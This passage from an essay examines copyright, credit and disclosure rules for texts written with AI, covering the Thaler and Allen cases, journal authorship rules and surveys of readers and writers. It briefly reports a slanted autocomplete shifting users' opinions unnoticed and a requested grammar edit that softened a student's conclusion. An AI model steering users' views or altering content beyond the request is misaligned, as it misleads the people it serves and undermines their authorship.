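Of the four questions about a co-written text, the one that matters most for copyright is who produced the words, although "expression" also includes how someone selects and arranges them. It makes no difference who had the idea or whether the assistant changed the writer's position. If a slanted autocomplete turned a woman against social media, she would still own every sentence she composed herself, including those that repeated arguments from the autocomplete.

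Copyright decides credit only in the sense of who can stop other people from copying the book. An examiner does not consider how hard the author worked, whether readers should admire her, or who should answer for mistakes. A likelihood score would not help the examiner, because it gives more credit for text that is hard to predict, whether or not that text is creative.

### Should detailed prompting count?

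Many people who commented on the U.S. Copyright Office's inquiry disagreed with its position on prompts. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued, in comments the Office quoted, that a person should be the author of an output if her instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect her original conception. Others compared repeated prompting to a painter adding paint until the canvas looks right. Chance doesn't rule out authorship in painting or photography. Jackson Pollock could not predict exactly where paint would land, and a wildlife photographer with a fixed camera cannot choose when an animal will appear.

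The Office answers that Pollock chose the colours and layers and applied them with his own movements, while the photographer chose the angle and exposure. A person who prompts a model makes fewer of the decisions that give the work its form. The Authors Guild compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel until a good result comes up. Gervais similarly argued that someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery does not become its painter by knowing what she wanted.

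Another objection is that copyright based on prompts could extend to ideas. The same prompt can produce countless pictures or stories. If writing the prompt made someone the author of them all, that person would own something close to a method for producing them, and US copyright law does not protect methods.

The Office's argument that the same prompt produces different outputs is weaker than its argument that prompts leave details unspecified. Some image generators let a user fix a "seed", a number that makes the same prompt produce nearly the same picture each time, but the user still hasn't chosen the cat's expression. A better model might include the wood and leave out the human hand, and it would still have to fill in whatever the prompt did not specify. The important thing is how much the model fills in, and it is hard to see why no prompt could ever specify enough.

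The disagreement may matter less for text than for pictures. The more exactly a writer specifies the wording of an essay, the more of the essay her prompt contains, and the Copyright Office would already protect that wording if it appeared in the output. The difficult cases are prompts that specify a story's events, characters and tone in detail but leave the sentences to the model.

Other countries vary in how much human contribution they require for copyright. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court protected an image from Stable Diffusion because its creator had used more than 150 prompts and made further adjustments, which the court considered a personal expression. The decision does not bind other Chinese courts. Under Japanese guidelines, the relevant factors include the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts and the selection of a result. South Korea's official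 guidance requires a person to contribute creatively to the form of the work, which is closer to the American rule.

### Thaler and Allen

US courts have ruled on whether a machine can be an author, but not yet on whether a person who writes detailed prompts can be. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. A federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That leaves the ruling in place, but Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Court could still consider the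 human authorship requirement in a later case.

Jason Allen's case is more relevant to writers because he claims to be the author himself. He used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art award at a state fair. He applied to register it in September 2022 without mentioning AI, but the Copyright Office knew from news coverage that he had used Midjourney. Allen told the examiner that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, so he had about 2,500 to choose from, not counting variations. He then retouched his choice in Photoshop and enlarged it.

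The U.S. Copyright Office found that Allen had added some creative work of his own, and offered to register it if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. He refused, and sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that in August 2025 he asked the judge to rule in his favour without a trial, comparing his use of AI to the use of a camera. The Office requested judgment in its own favour in January 2026. The case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling had been reported by early December.

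A victory for Allen would help the woman with the detailed outline argue that the generated sentences were hers. The judge could uphold the Office's refusal without deciding that prompts can never be enough, since the Office argues that he should defer to its factual findings if the evidence reasonably supports them.

Allen's evidence could also limit what the case decides. He would not show the Office his prompts and gave only a general description of what they covered, such as subject, tone, colours and composition. The judge can consider only the material the Office had, so he may have to rule on detailed prompting without seeing any of the prompts.

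## Disclosure rules and what readers and writers expect

The U.S. Copyright Office requires applicants to disclaim AI-generated text so that it can decide what they own. Scholarly journals require authors to declare their use of AI because readers need to know how far to trust a paper, and someone has to answer for it if it is wrong.

### Why a model cannot be an author

Medical journals widely follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these conditions:

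1. Contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. Draft the work, or review it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

A model could arguably meet the first two conditions, since it can analyse data and write a draft. ICMJE excludes it, however much of the paper it wrote, because it cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot state whether it has a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences.

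The four ICMJE conditions for authorship give little weight to wording. A scientist who designed an experiment and had a model write it up could meet the second condition by reviewing the draft critically, while someone who only edited the prose would belong in the acknowledgments. Copyright mainly protects the wording, not the experiment it describes.

### What authors have to declare

SARUA's *New publication guidelines and AI disclosure* (August 2026), a guide that Walter Claassen wrote for an association of southern African universities, summarises the current rules of the five largest academic publishers. They differ from ICMJE and COPE mainly on language editing:

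| | What authors must declare | Language editing | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Any use of AI in producing the work | No stated exemption | The cover letter, plus the acknowledgments (for writing) or the methods (for data, analysis and figures) |
| COPE | AI used for writing, images, or collecting and analysing data | No stated exemption | The methods or a similar section |
| Five largest publishers | Any use of generative AI, including for ideas, literature summaries and drafts | Exempt, as are changes of style | The text, and for some journals a separate statement |

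Disclosure rules can differ between journals, even within one publisher. Claassen stresses that disclosure concerns where text came from, so an author who has checked and rewritten a generated passage still has to declare it.

Several of these rules are recent. In January, ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says that reviewers and editors, as well as authors, should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

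COPE released new retraction guidelines in September 2025 (Library Learning Space, 2025). Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes a passage that lists "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" among the forms of misrepresentation that justify retraction. The passage sets no minimum level of AI involvement, so undeclared use of AI to fix grammar could in theory qualify. But editors will probably read it more narrowly, because the other items on the list are deception, fraud and fictitious authors.

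In the same month, the publishers' association STM proposed a classification of the ways authors use AI, because disclosure practices varied so much. A consultation on a global reporting standard followed, according to Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens*. Elsevier, one of the five publishers, has become more positive about what AI can add to research. Claassen's overall impression is that publishers now allow more uses of AI but are stricter about when and how authors declare them.

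### When readers and writers think disclosure is necessary

Publishers and editors write these rules, and readers and writers may have other views. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 adults in the United States to each read a description of one text that someone had written with AI and say whether disclosure was necessary. The researchers randomly assigned people to imagine being the text's reader or its writer. The texts ranged from cover letters to software tutorials and science fiction, and in every case nobody had forbidden the use of AI.

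The descriptions also varied four facts about the process:

- whether the writer could have produced something similar without AI
- how much effort the writer put in
- whether the writer steered the AI towards a clear plan or let it lead
- whether much of the AI's text went directly into the piece or the writer used it only as a reference

The main result was that writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of calling disclosure necessary. If 80% of readers said yes, about 45% of writers would. But this figure applies only to the researchers' baseline case, in which the AI led and the writer made little effort, could not have managed without it, and used none of its text directly. If the writer steered the AI and everything else stayed the same, the published coefficients imply that writers' odds were only about 4% lower. Averaged over all combinations of these conditions, writers' odds were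 roughly half those of readers.

The next table shows how much each fact multiplied the odds that people wanted disclosure. Numbers above 1 mean the fact raised those odds. The figures for writers come from combining the published coefficients.

| Fact about the process | Readers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| The writer steered the AI | 0.29 | 1.36 |
| Much of the AI's text went in directly | 2.56 | 2.27 |
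| The writer made a lot of effort | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| The writer could have managed without AI | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Readers cared most about who led the writing. Fang and colleagues conclude that steering lowered readers' demand for disclosure and raised writers'. The difference between the groups is clear, but the rise among writers is small enough that it could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.27, judging from the published standard errors). A safer conclusion is that steering lowered readers' demand and had no clear effect on writers'.

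Effort made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers because people often value work by the effort behind it. The margin of error for readers runs from 45% lower odds to 62% higher, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The last row is also uncertain, because the appendix swaps the labels on the two versions of that description. People wanted disclosure more when the writer could not have managed alone if the mistake is only in the appendix, but less if it is in the data.

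These judgments were about imaginary texts, and a real reader would rarely know whether the writer had steered the AI. Usually only the writer or a process log can supply the facts that mattered to readers, and a label that says only "AI-assisted" omits them. Fang and colleagues suggest that writing software could draft a fuller statement from its own records, let the writer correct it, and encourage disclosure most strongly when the AI had led.

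### How much credit people give

A related study, *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025), surveyed 155 IBM employees about how much credit an AI deserves for different kinds of help. All three researchers worked at IBM. They randomly assigned each participant a partner to imagine writing with, either an AI system (77 people) or a human colleague (78 people), and a type of text (academic, professional or technical). Everyone rated the same 18 situations on a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to 3 (the partner is the sole author), where 0 means equal authorship and −2 means the partner deserves an acknowledgment.

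| What the partner does | AI | Human colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Revises tone and style | −1.83 | −1.45 |
| Elaborates on ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79* |
| Writes about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writes the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Writes the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04* |

The asterisks mark differences between the AI and the colleague that could easily be chance.

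People gave more credit for content, such as ideas and factual corrections, than for form, such as grammar and style. Averaged over both kinds of partner, content scored −1.03 and form −1.94. An AI that wrote the whole text got more credit if it did so unasked. When the AI only offered recommendations, taking the initiative made no clear difference.

Participants generally gave the AI less credit than a colleague for the same work. Excluding an attention check, the AI scored lower in 15 of 17 situations, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. Some participants said that a person has to prompt the AI, decide what to publish and answer readers' questions. One thought that "the point of attribution is to determine who gets paid", which would leave a machine with no claim to credit. The gap was small for new ideas, so the AI may lose more credit for labour than for ideas.

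Many participants were unusually familiar with AI, and nearly a third developed, designed or studied it for work. The wording "you're writing" may also have encouraged people to favour themselves, though that would affect both kinds of partner. More importantly for co-writing, the researchers told participants to assume that every contribution ended up in the final text, so the scores don't cover suggestions the writer rejected.

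### A statement for the rejected suggestion

The same IBM researchers turned their findings into the AI Attribution Toolkit, a questionnaire that produces a standard statement in a short or long form. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* describes its three main questions. The woman who rejected the suggestion about addiction and then wrote about her brother and Instagram could answer them like this:

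| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How much work did the person do relative to the AI? | I wrote all of the words. |
| What did the AI contribute? | It suggested a sentence saying that social media is addictive. I rejected it, but my sentence about my brother came next, and the suggestion may have prompted it. |
| Who reviewed and approved the work? | I did. |

The second answer is useful because she separates the words from the idea and admits that she doesn't know where the idea came from. A short label would leave this out. The "No AI" label that He and colleagues put on their own paper would fit the wording of her piece but conceal the suggestion, and a label crediting the AI with the idea would go beyond what anyone knows.

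The toolkit relies on her to notice the suggestion, remember it and report it honestly. People often fail to notice or remember suggestions, so a week later she might answer "none" to the second question in good faith.

A writer might also have a reason not to disclose a suggestion she rejected. Justin Weisz, one of the researchers, told IBM Research that people fear disclosure will overshadow their own contributions. IBM's programmers were supposed to mark code they had written with an assistant, but were reluctant to, partly out of embarrassment. A writer who discloses a rejected suggestion risks the same embarrassment, even though the suggestion may not have helped her.

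### Contributions with no clear owner

A more fundamental objection is that there may sometimes be no correct answer to put in the form. In their July 2026 workshop proposal, Imteyaz and colleagues call this "contribution dissolution", and argue that it happens in stages when teams work through AI agents:

1. In ordinary teamwork, colleagues see each other propose and defend ideas, so they know who thought what and can hold that person to it.
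2. A person who develops an idea in conversation with a model may never establish which parts were hers.
3. She then has an agent rewrite the idea before she shares it. Her colleagues read the agent's version and can't tell whether she could defend it.
4. Another agent combines several people's versions into one document, and smooths over the disagreements between them.

If this is right, better records would not solve the problem, because the missing information never existed. Imteyaz and colleagues call the belief that the information exists and only needs recording "the documentation trap". They accept that records work when the contributions can be separated, as when someone uses an agent to check grammar.

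Their examples include two different problems. In one, an agent tidies a team's meeting notes and restructures the argument in a way that shifts credit for the main ideas. Suppose the original notes record that Ana found a flaw in a survey and Tom defended the survey, but the edited version reads "the team identified a flaw". Ana clearly found the flaw, and a saved copy of the original notes would restore her credit. In the harder case, Ana works alone with a chatbot for three days, until neither she nor anyone else can tell who first saw the flaw.

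Records can help a great deal in establishing who did what. *CreditMap*, a 2026 paper on scientific work with AI, tested how many of 250 questions about who had done what could be answered from different kinds of records. A full log of contributions was enough to answer 94% correctly, compared with 18% for the standard list of contributor roles that many journals use and 0% for a yes-or-no disclosure. But every question had a known correct answer, so the test doesn't show whether records help when there is no correct answer about who contributed what.

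Requiring authors to submit their prompts would not be enough either. Christoph Riedl, one of the workshop's organisers, says in Northeastern Global News' *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?* that a prompt captures only a small part of an exchange, which may last for days and draw on the chatbot's memories of earlier conversations.

The workshop proposal ends with a disclosure in which its organisers say they planned it and chose its themes without AI, then used Claude and Grammarly to refine the language and "streamline the structure". They argue that restructuring can shift credit for ideas, so a sceptical reader could ask how they know that didn't happen here. They could reply that they can defend every claim in the proposal, which is the test they think matters.

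Someone can be responsible for an idea even when it has no clear originator. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that even a perfect trace of the AI's influence would leave open whether the help was legitimate, whether it should reduce a professional's credit, and who is responsible if it causes harm. Those answers depend on the obligations of the setting. Under ICMJE's fourth condition, for example, authors agree to take responsibility for the work, wherever its ideas came from. ICMJE also expects authors to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts, and to trust the integrity of their work. That is harder if every draft they receive has already been through an AI agent.

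### Three views of what to require

The best argument for requiring writers to disclose any use of AI, however small, is that they are poor judges of which uses matter. Abdulhai and colleagues found that a request to fix an essay's grammar could soften its conclusion, and most people who used a slanted autocomplete did not think it had affected their argument. If writers report only what they consider important, they will leave out the influence they failed to notice. But if nearly every paper carried a declaration, readers would learn little from it unless it described how the author used the tool.

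The five largest publishers take a second view, that writers should disclose only substantive use. This keeps disclosures informative. It also fits the IBM survey, in which respondents thought an AI that corrected spelling deserved no credit and one that added ideas deserved secondary authorship. Writers may be more willing to comply if they don't have to attach a stigmatised label to a paper when AI only corrected its punctuation.

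Deciding what counts as substantive is difficult. In *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases*, a practitioner interviewed by He and Do described making all the connections in a document and having AI put them into words, so that "100% of the text is AI, but the thoughts are mine." Authors might disagree about whether that is polishing or drafting.

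A third view is that the named author is responsible whatever tool she used, so disclosure matters much less. An advantage of this rule is that it works even when nobody can establish where an idea came from. An editor who finds a false claim knows whom to contact without an AI detector, a usage log or an honest disclosure. The *AI Policy* of the academic publisher John Benjamins, updated in November 2026, reflects part of this view. Under the policy, users are responsible for understanding a tool's limitations, and disclosing AI use does not excuse plagiarism or faked results.

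Holding authors responsible for a paper doesn't help readers decide how carefully to check it before something goes wrong. It also works only if the author can answer for the contents, and she may not be able to if she never understood the argument she signed. Responsibility therefore works better as a supplement to disclosure than as a replacement. ICMJE already requires both: authors must declare AI use and accept responsibility for the result.

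### Would a rule reveal a changed position?

GPT-5 mini's grammar edit made the sceptical student's conclusion about self-driving cars milder. If the student were submitting to a journal, the five largest publishers would apparently require no disclosure, because the student asked for language correction. Under ICMJE's rules, the acknowledgments would name GPT-5 mini and say that the author had used it for grammar. A reader would have no reason to suspect that the conclusion had changed.

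Even a detailed disclosure form can lack a specific place to report that AI changed the writer's view. Louisiana State University's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Responsibility Statement* lists uses such as grammar checking, outlining, and "brainstorming or idea generation". It has no specific entry for a changed view, though the writer could describe one under "other uses".

Claassen's guide comes closest to requiring such a disclosure. He reasons that readers assume a position in an article is the author's own, so the author should tell them if it came from generative AI. This would cover someone who asked a chatbot which side to take and adopted its answer, but not a writer whose opinion shifted while she used a slanted autocomplete, because she would probably believe the position was hers. Imteyaz told Northeastern Global News that a disclosure can't capture an influence the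 writer never recognised.

None of these rules would reliably reveal that an assistant had changed a writer's position. To do that, a rule would at least have to require authors to record their views before they used the assistant. Scientists who preregister a study already do something similar for their hypotheses, but not for the opinions they express when discussing the results.

Journals may not want to police a model's influence on the conclusions of individual papers. An author persuaded by a model's good argument is in much the same position as one persuaded by a colleague at a seminar, and she is responsible for her conclusion in both cases. The greater danger is a slanted assistant that pushes thousands of authors the same way. Even a brief disclosure could help here, because if someone later discovered the slant, researchers could compare papers whose authors disclosed using that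 assistant with papers whose authors disclosed using another. The comparison would be imperfect because authors choose their own tools. It would also miss authors who used the assistant only for polishing, which publishers exempt from disclosure.
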